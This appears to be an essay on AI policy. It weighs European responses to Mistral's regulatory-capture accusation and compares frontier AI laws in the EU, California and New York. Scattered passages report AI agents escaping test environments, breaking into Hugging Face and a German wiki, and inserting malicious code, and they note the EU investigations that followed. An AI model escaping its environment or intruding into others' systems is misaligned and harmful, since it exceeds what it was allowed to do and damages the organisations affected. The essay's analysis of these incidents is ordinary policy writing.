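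They recommended reserving seats for allied governments and public interest groups. Another possibility is to have someone other than the companies write the text. LaCasse reported on 4 December, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft had signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten commitments that came out of a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit, drafted them, though the companies presumably had some influence on the wording during the negotiations, which lasted about two months.

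Mistral could find out how closed the three-company body is by applying to join once it opens. A refusal, or a fee that only the largest companies could afford, would be better evidence for its accusation than anything it offered in September.

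## Responses from European companies and governments

Like Mistral, a French minister, a German ministry, a trade association and other technology companies in Europe had objected to the American proposals by 18 September, Loeve and colleagues reported. Some of them suspected the American companies' motives, while others thought Europe could not risk slowing down, whoever proposed it. The president of the European Commission, however, offered to help the Americans slow down.

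### Suspicion of the American companies

Roland Lescure, the French finance minister, came closest to repeating Mistral's accusation. He told Reuters he could clearly see the companies' self-interest in "making everyone behind them slow down so they can stay in first place". His criticism fits an industry-wide slowdown better than Amodei's plan, which was aimed at the frontier companies.

The Business Index's *France's Finance Minister Accuses Anthropic and OpenAI of AI Protectionism* (2026) summarises Lescure's complaint as one about American dominance, a broader charge than Mistral's. Trump's administration opposed the plan, which is odd if the plan protected American dominance.

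Lescure's agreement with Mistral is weak evidence for its accusation, because Bpifrance, the French state's investment bank, has invested in Mistral, and a finance minister is expected to want French companies to do well.

Raphael Auphan, chief operating officer of the Swiss software company Proton, called the proposals "totally self-serving" at an event in Paris on 16 September. He thought the American companies wanted to keep customers dependent on their services. Proton sells private alternatives to American email and cloud storage, so it gains when customers worry about that dependence. It also launched an AI assistant in 2025 that ran partly on Mistral's open-weight models. Auphan's theory also has a gap, because customers depend on Claude or ChatGPT only while nobody else offers anything as good, and a leader that slows down makes it easier for competitors to catch up.

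Neither man cited new evidence. Their remarks show that other Europeans shared Mistral's suspicion, but don't make it much more likely to be true. If the American companies were sincere, both complaints would amount to little more than the possibility that the plan would help those companies unintentionally.

The critics' positions match their interests about as well as the Americans' do. *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta was also behind the leaders, rejected the slowdown on 15 September and argued that competition already gives laboratories an incentive to build safely. The leading companies mostly wanted to slow down, while several of those behind them did not. Self-interest would explain this pattern, but so would honest fear, if the people who work with the most capable models are the most frightened by them.

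### Thresholds and open models

Ben Brooks, head of public policy at the German startup Black Forest Labs, warned that using arbitrary thresholds to enforce a gap between big laboratories and new entrants "will chill open innovation at or near the frontier". The company is best known for its image generators and publishes the weights of some of them, so it has a direct interest in light rules for open models.

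His complaint could apply even though thresholds normally spare small developers, because a threshold can discourage them from releasing better models. Suppose a small developer could earn $30 million a year from a model just under a threshold, or $40 million from a better one just over it, but crossing the threshold would add $15 million a year in testing costs. The better model would leave it with $25 million, so it would release the weaker one. A company with billions in revenue could easily afford the testing.

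Abolishing the threshold would not help this developer, because it would then have to pay for testing either model. It would be better to make the costs rise gradually, or to exempt small companies even when their models are large, as Anthropic's June proposal did.

Brooks is right that such lines are somewhat arbitrary. A model doesn't become dangerous the moment its training passes 10²⁵ calculations, and a large image generator may be much less useful to a hacker than a smaller model that writes code. Thresholds based on tested capabilities, like those Hassabis proposed, would be less arbitrary but harder to apply before training begins. A badly placed threshold would deter small developers even if the people who chose it cared only about safety. Brooks therefore supports Mistral's claim about the effect of regulation more than its claim about the purpose behind it.

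Clément Delangue, who runs the French-American company Hugging Face, wrote on X in the week of Amodei's essay, "It's not time to slow down but to accelerate", even though OpenAI's agents had broken into his company in July. He also endorsed Amodei's proposal to put independent evaluators inside AI companies.

These positions are compatible because checking whether a company's agents can escape need not limit how quickly the company improves them. Delangue's company, Hugging Face, has an interest in both because it hosts models, many of them open-weight, and benefits when developers publish more. By mid-October it was also in early talks with Anthropic about the evaluation work, though Delangue may not have expected this when he endorsed the idea.

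His endorsement fits poorly with the view that the whole plan was designed to hurt smaller companies, because he is a prominent supporter of open models and he accepted the only step Anthropic had committed to. He rejected a slower pace, the part of the plan whose effect on smaller companies is hardest to predict.

### Europe's need to catch up

Germany's digital ministry considered it unrealistic to stop AI development, given Europe's need for digital sovereignty, the ability to rely on technology it controls. Amodei, however, had proposed only slowing development. The ministry has a political stake in the matter, since German governments have promised for years to make the country less dependent on foreign technology.

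In June, export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models, showing Europeans what technological dependence could mean. Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) described the reaction as a "wake-up call". Days later, technological dependence topped the agenda at Vivatech, a large technology fair in Paris, according to AFP's *Sovereignty fears to dog AI enthusiasm at France's Vivatech* (2026).

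Sovereignty is a good reason for Europe to want its own models, whether or not Amodei means what he writes. Even a sincere American company has to obey the American government, so a European hospital or ministry that relied on its models would lose them if that government ordered the company to cut off access.

Daniel Abbou, who heads Germany's AI industry association, told Reuters that for European companies "this debate is irrelevant" because they first had to catch up. The association's members would benefit from public support for catching up, so he has an interest in making that the priority.

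If Abbou was right that the rules were irrelevant to European developers, Mistral had little to complain about, because the rules could not also be rigged against those developers. He may have been thinking of the many German companies that build products on other companies' models and, unlike Mistral, have no plans to reach the frontier. But even those companies have a stake in the debate, because careless agents can harm them, as the takeover of the German wiki showed.

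Technology leaders still wanted Europe to catch up in November, when they told the EU that it could not "sleep through the AI revolution". Euronews' *Europe's AI leaders warn the window to compete is closing* (2026) reported the warning. If Europe is losing its chance to compete because the Americans are pulling further ahead, an American slowdown would give it more time. Europe's need to catch up is a strong argument against slowing down European developers, but a poor one against letting Anthropic and OpenAI slow themselves down.

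### Rules that companies write for themselves

Kristian Kersting, professor of AI at the Technical University of Darmstadt, called Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture". He said it "is no longer genuine regulation" if a few large companies decide what counts as dangerous, select their own inspectors and demand an exemption from competition law. Kersting has less at stake commercially than the company executives, although European AI researchers may receive more public money if governments decide to catch up with the Americans.

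Each of these powers is fairly ordinary by itself, since companies often define dangers in their internal safety rules and most large companies choose their own auditors. But the law licenses auditors and sets the standards they apply, so a company that picks a friendly one still can't decide what counts as fraud. In Kersting's description, the AI companies would both set the standard and choose the inspector, and an exemption would weaken one of the few outside checks left.

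Three leading developers could, for example, agree that any downloadable model is dangerous. Inspectors they had chosen could confirm that a Mistral model met this definition, and the three might then agree not to sell cloud services to anyone who offered it. Mistral could normally challenge such a boycott under competition law, but a broad enough exemption would remove that protection. Nobody has proposed this, and the narrow waiver that Amodei requested in September would probably not allow it. The example shows how companies could use the three powers together against a competitor, even if they sincerely believed that open models were dangerous.

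This is the best of the European objections because it would hold even if the companies were sincere. It also adds an explanation of how self-regulation could exclude a competitor, which Mistral's accusation lacked. Kersting described something closer to self-regulation with legal protection than to regulatory capture in the usual sense, since nobody had yet set up a regulator to capture.

Kersting's criticism fits some parts of Amodei's plan better than others. Anthropic has chosen its own evaluators and is paying one of them, and the three-company standards body would let developers set the standards they are tested against. But Amodei also wanted a law, and wrote that companies should work together "in parallel with the regulatory route" because legislation takes time. The criticism is fair while the voluntary arrangements operate alone, but it would be much weaker if a legislature set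 the definitions and chose the inspectors instead.

In *„Wir wollen Künstliche Intelligenz“*, an article for the German digital rights site netzpolitik.org, Rudl (2026) reported that some people found it hard to tell the industry's apocalyptic warnings from a publicity campaign. He thought democratic societies had to restrain the AI companies as well as the technology. He wrote that the companies were resisting regulation and would rather regulate themselves or, as Musk had suggested, check one another.

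Mistral accuses AI companies of pushing for regulation, whereas Rudl accuses them of trying to avoid it. Rudl's accusation is too sweeping in Anthropic's case, since the company published a legislative proposal in June. Both complaints can still be partly true, because a company may want rules for its competitors and discretion for itself. But people who agree with Rudl would usually want more public regulation, which Mistral might not welcome.

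### Von der Leyen's support for pacing

Loeve and colleagues list Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, among the policymakers who shared the critics' concerns. They mention her remark that EU rules put Europe in a position to shape global efforts against the risks, but she also supported slowing down in the same speech.

Von der Leyen gave her annual State of the Union address to the European Parliament on 16 September, the day after Mistral's statement. She warned that self-improving models posed growing dangers and that AI could enable hacking on an unprecedented scale. She promised to invite the main frontier laboratories to discuss "how we can support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier", according to The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026). She also wanted to work with Canada, the United Kingdom and other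 partners on evaluating models and giving early warning of danger.

One of von der Leyen's reasons was that the companies themselves had asked for a slowdown. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) quotes her as saying, "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too." Lescure would not accept this, because he thinks those people have a reason to exaggerate. But von der Leyen also cited agents that had escaped their environments and inserted malicious code, and that evidence doesn't depend on trusting the companies. Her case would have been harder to attack if she had relied on those incidents alone.

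She has political interests too. The Commission helps enforce the EU's AI Act, which she called "a crucial piece to putting guardrails in place". The Commission becomes more important if other governments treat Brussels as a centre of AI safety. She has also found an advantage in Europe's weak position, telling Parliament that Europe could get the greatest value from AI without developing the frontier models itself. Soares and Jahangir describe this as a major change from 2025, when the Commission said European AI was essential to the continent's independence.

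This must have been uncomfortable for Mistral, which many people consider Europe's best hope of building a frontier model. The rest of her plan may suit the company better. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) promises initiatives for industrial AI in health, transport, food and farming, advanced manufacturing, and defence and space. Mistral already sells models to businesses and public bodies, so it could win much of this work without having the world's best model.

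Members of the European Parliament gave her ideas a mixed reception, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026). The sceptics noted that most leading developers are based outside Europe. That limits Europe's power over training in California, but American companies must follow European law to sell their models to Europeans. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, had already pointed out that much of what Amodei wanted became law in Europe in August 2025, and that he didn't mention it. On this view, Europe has more influence than the sceptics allowed.

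### Researchers and campaigners

Risto Uuk welcomed von der Leyen's unusual directness about autonomous agents and self-improving systems, but wanted her to go further. He leads European policy at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and co-founded an AI safety laboratory at the university KU Leuven. He told Soares and Jahangir that Brussels still lacked "clear red lines" and independent evaluation of the most powerful systems, and had not explained what it would do if nobody could show that a system would remain under meaningful human control.

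Uuk's institute has campaigned for years for stricter rules, but it sells no models and would gain no market share from them. His criticism goes further than von der Leyen's invitation to the laboratories, because a red line would impose a limit on the companies, while talks about supporting the industry's efforts leave them to decide how much to do.

Nicole Lemke, a researcher at the think tank interface, thought the invitation would help Europe establish itself as a body that governs frontier risks. But she warned that expertise, including the expertise needed to evaluate frontier models, accumulates where companies build them. She said Europe needed enough technical depth to keep an advantage in applying AI, even if it did not win the race. Her point gives a safety reason for supporting companies like Mistral, since Europe may have few people who can inspect frontier models if few people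 there can build them.

Cori Crider, executive director of the Future of Tech Institute and a longtime campaigner against the power of large technology companies, was "not thrilled" to hear von der Leyen copy Amodei's language "almost wholesale" in the speech. Crider thought Europe knew it needed its own infrastructure but kept behaving as if it could advance only through those companies. Her criticism is close to the worry about sovereignty, but she objects to dependence on large American companies, not necessarily to slower progress.

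Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found it ironic that von der Leyen praised guardrails, because he thought the Commission had worked with the technology industry to weaken Europe's digital rules. If he is right, the industry has mostly lobbied Brussels for less regulation, which fits poorly with the idea that large companies want rules that burden their competitors. But the industry includes many companies, so its lobbying is weak evidence about Anthropic in particular.

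Stanciuc noted that von der Leyen did not say when she would meet the laboratories or which ones she would invite. The Commission's document refers to "the main frontier labs", while Soares and Jahangir understood her to mean the leading American ones. If she invited only American labs to discuss how fast frontier AI should advance, Mistral would have a good reason to complain to Brussels.

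## Whether existing AI laws favour large developers

The European Union, California and New York had all passed laws on frontier AI before Mistral made its accusation. These laws are a better test of the accusation than the autumn's proposals because they have already settled who must comply and what compliance involves. A company can gain from a rule that also costs it money, so judging the laws requires some economics.

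### How a rule can help the companies it burdens

Stigler's 1971 paper *The theory of economic regulation* argues that powerful industries often seek regulation rather than cash from the government because newcomers can claim a share of a subsidy, whereas a barrier to entry keeps the profits with the companies already in the market. Stigler therefore expected every industry with enough political power to try to control entry. His examples included the American airline regulator, which had not allowed a new trunk airline since its creation in 1938, and the federal deposit insurer, which had cut the rate at which new commercial banks opened by 60%.

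George Stigler's most useful example for judging AI laws is a limit on truck loads from the early 1930s. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more. Serving a second station let the truck take business from the railway without adding to the wear on the road. A provision like that is good evidence that somebody designed the rule to hold back a competitor.

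Stigler also found that weight limits were looser in states where farmers owned many trucks, and where railways mostly carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. But even in his own example, the railways did not simply get what they wanted. States with better roads also allowed heavier trucks, at least four-wheeled ones, as one would expect if legislators were concerned about road damage.

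George Stigler wrote in "The Theory of Economic Regulation", now the standard reference on regulatory capture, that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". A critic in ProMarket, an online publication about competition policy, thinks he obviously overstated his case. Stigler also found that politics can favour small companies. When the American government limited oil imports in 1959, it gave the smallest refineries quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they used each day and the largest 3.8%. An exemption for small AI developers may have a similar political origin.

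A leading company can also gain by raising its competitors' costs, even if they all stay in the market. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, argued that this can be profitable immediately, whereas selling below cost to drive competitors out of business loses money at first and may never pay off. One of their examples is a compulsory product standard that excludes competitors and costs the dominant company almost nothing.

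In their model a dominant company sets the price and many small competitors follow it. Suppose a rule raises the competitors' marginal cost, which is the cost of supplying one more unit, by M. If the dominant company keeps its output the same, the market price rises by

M ÷ (1 + E ÷ ((1 − s) × F))

where E measures how strongly customers respond to the price, F measures how strongly the small companies' supply responds to it, and s is the dominant company's market share. The dominant company gains if the rule raises its own average cost by less than this. With E at 1, F at 2 and a market share of 50%, a rule that adds $1 to the competitors' marginal cost raises the price by 50 cents. The dominant company then profits from the rule as long as its own cost rises by less than 50 cents a unit.

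The model fits AI safety laws imperfectly, because most of the cost of complying is fixed. A developer writes one safety policy whether it has a thousand customers or a million, so the policy adds nothing to the cost of serving another customer. A fixed cost affects prices mainly by driving competitors out of the market or keeping them from entering, a possibility Salop and Scheffman allowed for. Hviid and Olczak later extended the theory to this case in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*. A fixed cost that Mistral could survive would therefore help Anthropic less than one might think, though it would leave Mistral with less money to improve its models.

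A law that cost every developer $5 million a year would take 5% of revenue from a company earning $100 million and 0.05% from one earning $10 billion. If the law exempted companies with revenue below $500 million, it would slightly favour the smaller company, which would pay nothing while the larger one still paid 0.05%. But a company whose revenue grew from $499 million to $501 million would suddenly owe about 1% of its revenue.

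In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, showed why it is hard to judge a rule by its supporters. Baptists supported laws that closed bars on Sundays because they disapproved of alcohol, and bootleggers supported them because the bars were competitors. Yandle thought that interest groups do best when there is a widely shared public concern to address. In the AI debate, the safety researchers would be the Baptists and a leading developer the bootlegger, although someone like Amodei could easily be both.

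Yandle also gave another reason why rules may hurt small companies. Regulators like simple requirements that apply to everyone, because these are easier to enforce and leave fewer decisions to get wrong. A law could therefore burden Mistral even if no one at Anthropic or OpenAI wanted it to.

Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's view that rules which improve health or safety may still reduce competition. Large drug companies can afford the trials that prove a new medicine safe more easily than small ones can, and the costs of the American banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the market. This is a good argument for keeping the cost to small companies as low as safety allows, though few people would abolish drug trials because of it.

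### The three laws compared

The European law has the lower compute threshold and no revenue threshold, so it reaches smaller developers than the American laws do.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ calculations | 10²⁶ calculations | 10²⁶ calculations |
| Revenue threshold for the full duties | None | $500 million | $500 million |
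| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Start | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Mistral | Very probably under the full duties | Probably exempt for now | Probably exempt for now |

### The EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model has to document it, publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy. The duties are much heavier for models with "systemic risk", whose developers must also test them, including by attacking them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations has systemic risk. A developer can argue that its model is not dangerous despite its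 size, and the Commission can designate a smaller model as having systemic risk, for example because very many businesses use it.

These duties very probably apply to Mistral. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that training Mistral Large 2, a 2024 model, took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, twice the threshold.

A company can reach the European threshold without being rich. If an AI chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁵ calculations take about 7 million chip-hours and cost about $14 million. Reaching the American threshold of 10²⁶ costs ten times as much. Neither figure includes staff, data or failed experiments. Chips also get cheaper, so a fixed threshold will cover smaller companies every year. LawAI, a think tank on AI law, defends thresholds as a way to keep rules narrow and proportionate, but thinks legislators will need to update them.

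The Act exempts developers who release a model under a free and open licence from most of the documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk. Mistral therefore loses this exemption for its largest models, and it would struggle to track serious incidents involving copies that other people run on their own machines.

Fines can also take a larger share of a small developer's turnover. The maximum is 15% of turnover (€15 million) for a company with turnover of €100 million, compared with 3% for any company above €500 million, though the Commission has to keep fines proportionate. An industry code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, also offers simpler procedures to small companies, but Mistral is probably now too large to use most of these procedures.

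The AI Act is the best evidence that AI regulation disadvantages companies like Mistral, but poor evidence that American developers designed it to do so. *Time* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken the Act, partly by arguing that its general-purpose models were not in themselves high-risk. Mistral also lobbied against the rules for such models, so the two companies wanted much the same thing. In July 2025 Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic all said they would sign the code of practice, and Anthropic praised it for promoting transparency, safety and accountability. Meta, which is much larger than Mistral, refused to sign.

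### The Commission's planned investigations

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's sale in Europe and impose fines.

The first known targets of enforcement under the EU's AI rules are American. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's break-ins. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that by December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission had asked for more detail about the break-ins and whether they had affected any organisation in the EU, and officially it was still assessing the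 companies' replies.

Constantin (2026) noted in October, in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the break-ins. The Act exempts research, and the agents escaped during tests. The people who described the Commission's plans to Bloomberg thought the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption fits OpenAI's prototype better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which had already been released, although the test itself could still count as research.

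Anthropic and OpenAI are the first companies to face investigation under the AI Act, which would be unlikely if the Act were a tool of the leading American developers. The possible fines are also large enough to matter to them, since 3% of $50 billion in revenue would be $1.5 billion.

Both companies had admitted to break-ins, which gives the Commission an obvious reason for its choice, though some Americans might suspect it of protecting a European company. A ruling against the two companies would also set a precedent for Mistral, which would then have to assess the risks of its own internal tests. Mistral could not easily object, because it had called for better infrastructure and oversight for agents.

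### California's SB 53

California's legislators wanted to follow the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, which covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The full duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates stops a rich company from avoiding these duties by putting its models into a small subsidiary.

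A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, update it at least once a year, and follow it. Catastrophic risks are those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. With each new frontier model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of the extent to which outsiders took part in them. It must also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months.

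A frontier developer with lower revenue has much less to do. It must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date, supported languages and intended uses, which might take an employee an afternoon. Like large developers, it must report critical safety incidents within 15 days and must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risks. The penalties apply to large developers, and only California's attorney general can sue to collect them, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025).

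The law would apply to Mistral only if it trained a model with about five times the estimated compute of Mistral Large 2. Its newer models may be closer to the threshold, and Mistral will probably have to cross it to match the leading American developers.

SB 53 has no special rules for open-weight models. The law requires large developers to describe how they protect "unreleased model weights", so publishing a model's weights does not violate this requirement.

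Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, before it became law. Amodei linked to it in his November essay when he wrote that Anthropic had long supported requirements to assess risks. OpenAI was less enthusiastic. In August 2025 it had asked California's governor to let developers meet the state's requirements by following federal or European rules, and after the bill passed it welcomed the provisions that might allow this. Mistral does not seem to have taken a public position.

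The legislature noted that the major developers had already published such frameworks voluntarily, so complying with the law would cost Anthropic little. This matches one of Salop and Scheffman's conditions, that the rule be cheap for the company supporting it. But the law would raise costs for other large developers that had published less, and companies of Mistral's size would mostly be unaffected.

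The bill's history also gives little sign that large developers designed it to gain an advantage. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists advocacy groups, including Encode Justice and the Secure AI Project, as its sponsors. Legislators later cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed whistleblower protections for contractors, and let developers withhold their risk assessments of internally used models from the public. If large developers lobbied for these changes, they were trying to reduce the bill's burden on themselves.

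The exemption may change. The legislature warned that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. From January 2027, a state agency will also recommend each year whether to change the definitions, and it must consider the views of open-source developers.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a harsher bill in 2025, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The rewritten version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), cuts these maximums to $1 million and $3 million and copies most of California's definitions and duties. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of establishing, or having good reason to believe, that it happened, which is much sooner than California requires.

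New York also requires registration. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) provides that "no large frontier developer may develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. The company must list its addresses, main owners and contacts in the statement and renew it at least every two years. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, plus the fee it owes.

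This duty is the closest of any in the three laws to the licences that Stigler described. But the airline regulator could refuse new airlines, whereas the New York law gives officials no stated power to reject a complete statement because they dislike the model or think the market has enough developers.

The fee could be a problem for a developer just above the threshold. Large developers pay "pro rata", but the law does not specify in proportion to what. If the regulator divided its costs equally, a company with $501 million in revenue would pay as much as Google. The regulator can also add reporting requirements without a vote by the legislature, so compliance costs may rise.

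Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register under the state's RAISE Act by 1 January 2027. On 17 November, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

Mistral would have to register only if it passed both thresholds. Mensch said in January 2026 that he expected revenue of more than €1 billion that year. If he was right, Mistral will exceed the revenue threshold in 2027, and the full duties will then apply if it also passes the compute threshold. The law has no exemption for foreign companies.

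When New York's governor signed the act in December 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support and called for a federal law as well. At about the same time, a political fund backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was campaigning against Alex Bores, one of the law's main sponsors. This suggests that OpenAI was not promoting the law for its own advantage, but does not prove it, because Brockman gave the money personally. Mistral seems to have made no public comment on this law either.

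Illinois has passed a third state law, which takes effect in 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a fast-changing technology. The institute generally favours free markets, so it would have little reason to approve of laws that protected incumbents. Complying with several similar laws creates extra work, but most of it falls on companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

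### Evidence from Europe's data protection law

The AI laws are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on competition. But economists have studied the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018 and applies to both small and large companies.

*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) examined which outside suppliers of services such as advertising and visitor statistics more than 27,000 leading websites used. The websites cut their use of these suppliers by 15% for visitors in the EU in the week after the GDPR took effect. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and market concentration rose by 17%. Google and Facebook accounted for much of the increase. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it persisted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely.

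In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, Peukert and colleagues (2022) followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and found a similar pattern. Suppliers in general lost business, but Google lost relatively less and gained market share.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen and colleagues, 2022) used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. It attributed the loss of about a third of the available apps to the GDPR and found that the number of new apps entering the store fell by half. The evidence depends heavily on timing, so other changes in the app store could explain some of the fall. The study also counted apps, and a market can lose many little-used apps without becoming much more concentrated.

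These studies support Mistral's general suspicion, since a law that wasn't intended to help Google seems to have done so. They also suggest how a law could favour large AI developers. Websites were responsible for how their suppliers handled personal data, and many apparently felt safer with a well-known supplier. A bank worried about its own liability might choose OpenAI over Mistral for the same reason, even if the law exempted Mistral.

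The GDPR has no general exemption for companies with revenue below $500 million, so studies of its effects are a better guide to AI laws without such an exemption. Its rules also affect how companies collect and share data every day, while the American AI laws mostly require documents and reports. The largest measured increase in market concentration had mostly disappeared within about seven months. It would be reasonable to expect a broad AI law to give well-known developers some temporary advantage, but these figures are not enough to predict its size.

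Thresholds can also hold back innovation, as Brooks warned. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) studied French companies, which face many additional labour rules once they have 50 employees. Companies just below that size were less likely to innovate, apparently because growth would bring them under the rules. The paper estimated that the rules acted like a 2.5% tax on profits and reduced innovation across the economy by about 5.4%. A developer with revenue of $490 million might likewise hesitate to innovate, though the reward for building a leading AI model probably outweighs the cost of writing a safety framework.

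### Research on industry influence

Wei and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about regulatory capture. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, where companies influence which problems politicians discuss, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. Ten were concerned about companies' influence over academic research. The experts mostly feared that capture would lead to weak AI regulation, no regulation, or rules that put too much weight on some goals at the expense of others.

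Mistral's accusation fits the last of these fears best, because a company could promote rules about extreme risks partly to draw attention away from competition. But the more common worry, that companies want weak rules or none, counts against the accusation. The study records what a small group of experts believed in 2024 and does not measure how much influence companies had. Still, the worry about weak rules fits what happened to the laws, since both American states reduced their penalties and OpenAI lobbied to weaken the European one.

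Anthropic is a partial exception, because it asked for some of these rules. It could also influence laws more subtly, if legislators treat its existing practices as the model for everyone. SB 53 shows some sign of this, as its main requirement is a document that the major developers were already publishing. But copying an established practice is also a sensible way to write a law about an unfamiliar technology, so this similarity alone is weak evidence of capture.

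### Features that would support the accusation

The clearest warning sign that a law favours large developers would be a licence that officials could refuse, particularly if existing developers advised them on who should get one. None of the three laws requires such a licence. New York's registration could become one if legislators let the regulator judge whether a developer's safety plans were good enough. That might be justified for very dangerous models, but the law would need published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal so that officials could not keep a newcomer waiting indefinitely.

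A law that imposed high fixed costs and did not exempt small companies would also support Mistral's case. The AI Act comes closest to this, because Mistral faces the same main duties as developers with many times its revenue. A revenue threshold like the American one would reduce Mistral's burden, but it would also exempt a company with little revenue and a dangerous model. Europe could instead keep the safety duties for every dangerous model and pay part of small developers' testing costs.

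None of the three laws bans open-weight models, but limits on these models need the most careful scrutiny because they can hurt Mistral while serving a real safety purpose. A ban on publishing the weights of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations would be suspicious, since many such models are far behind the frontier. If a model had helped testers design a biological weapon, a ban on publishing its weights would not be suspicious, even if it protected Anthropic's sales.

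California's law has revenue exemptions, lighter duties for smaller developers and regular reviews of its thresholds, and New York's has the first two. These provisions all count against the accusation. Mistral can fairly complain about the cost of the European law, but the American laws that Anthropic supported require almost nothing of Mistral until it trains a much larger model.

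## Mistral's own interests and its record on regulation

Mistral also wants rules. In April 2026 it published 22 requests to the European Union, several of which would put the companies it accused in September at a disadvantage. Most of the requests make sense given what Mistral sells.

### What Mistral sells and who owns it

Mistral gives many of its models away and earns money from companies that want help using them. Maddyness lists business licences and chatbot subscriptions as sources of revenue, and Mistral also rents out computing power and sells tools for building agents. It keeps some of its models closed. Fortune (2025) reported that business customers pay for access to both the open and closed models, and Mensch acknowledged keeping "some trade secrets". According to Euronews' *What to know about Mistral's new model* (2026), Mistral presented ML4, nicknamed "Le Chonk", in October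 2026 and said it would be the strongest open-weight model outside China.

Large customers are mainly buying independence. A bank that runs a Mistral model on its own machines can keep using it whatever Washington or Mistral decides. Mistral's September funding announcement, *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, names Airbus, ASML and HSBC among more than 125 large corporate customers. The export controls that cut Europeans off from Anthropic's best models in June greatly strengthened Mistral's sales pitch.

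The latest firm revenue figure is from February 2026, when Mensch put annualised revenue at "north of $400m", up from $20 million a year earlier, according to Sharecast News (2026). Annualised revenue is a short period's revenue scaled up to a full year, so Mistral had not yet earned that much. Maddyness put a similar measure at €300 million (about $350 million) in September 2025, which suggests that most of the growth came before that autumn. VentureBeat reported that Mistral had 1,000 employees by May and was aiming for revenue of €1 billion in 2026.

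*Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 8 September, a week before Mistral's accusation, that the company had completed Europe's largest technology funding round. Its valuation had nearly doubled in a year, but was still only about a fortieth of Anthropic's. Investors were paying for growth, since the valuation was about 60 times February's annualised revenue and 21 times the revenue Mistral hoped for in 2026.

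Samsung led Mistral's funding round, and one of the two co-leaders was the Scaleup Europe Fund. The European Commission set up this fund of roughly €5 billion so that large European technology companies would not have to raise money abroad. The Commission enforces the AI Act against OpenAI and Anthropic while a fund it created owns part of Mistral, their competitor. This is an apparent conflict of interest, although a private firm, EQT, manages the fund and there is no sign that the stake has influenced enforcement.

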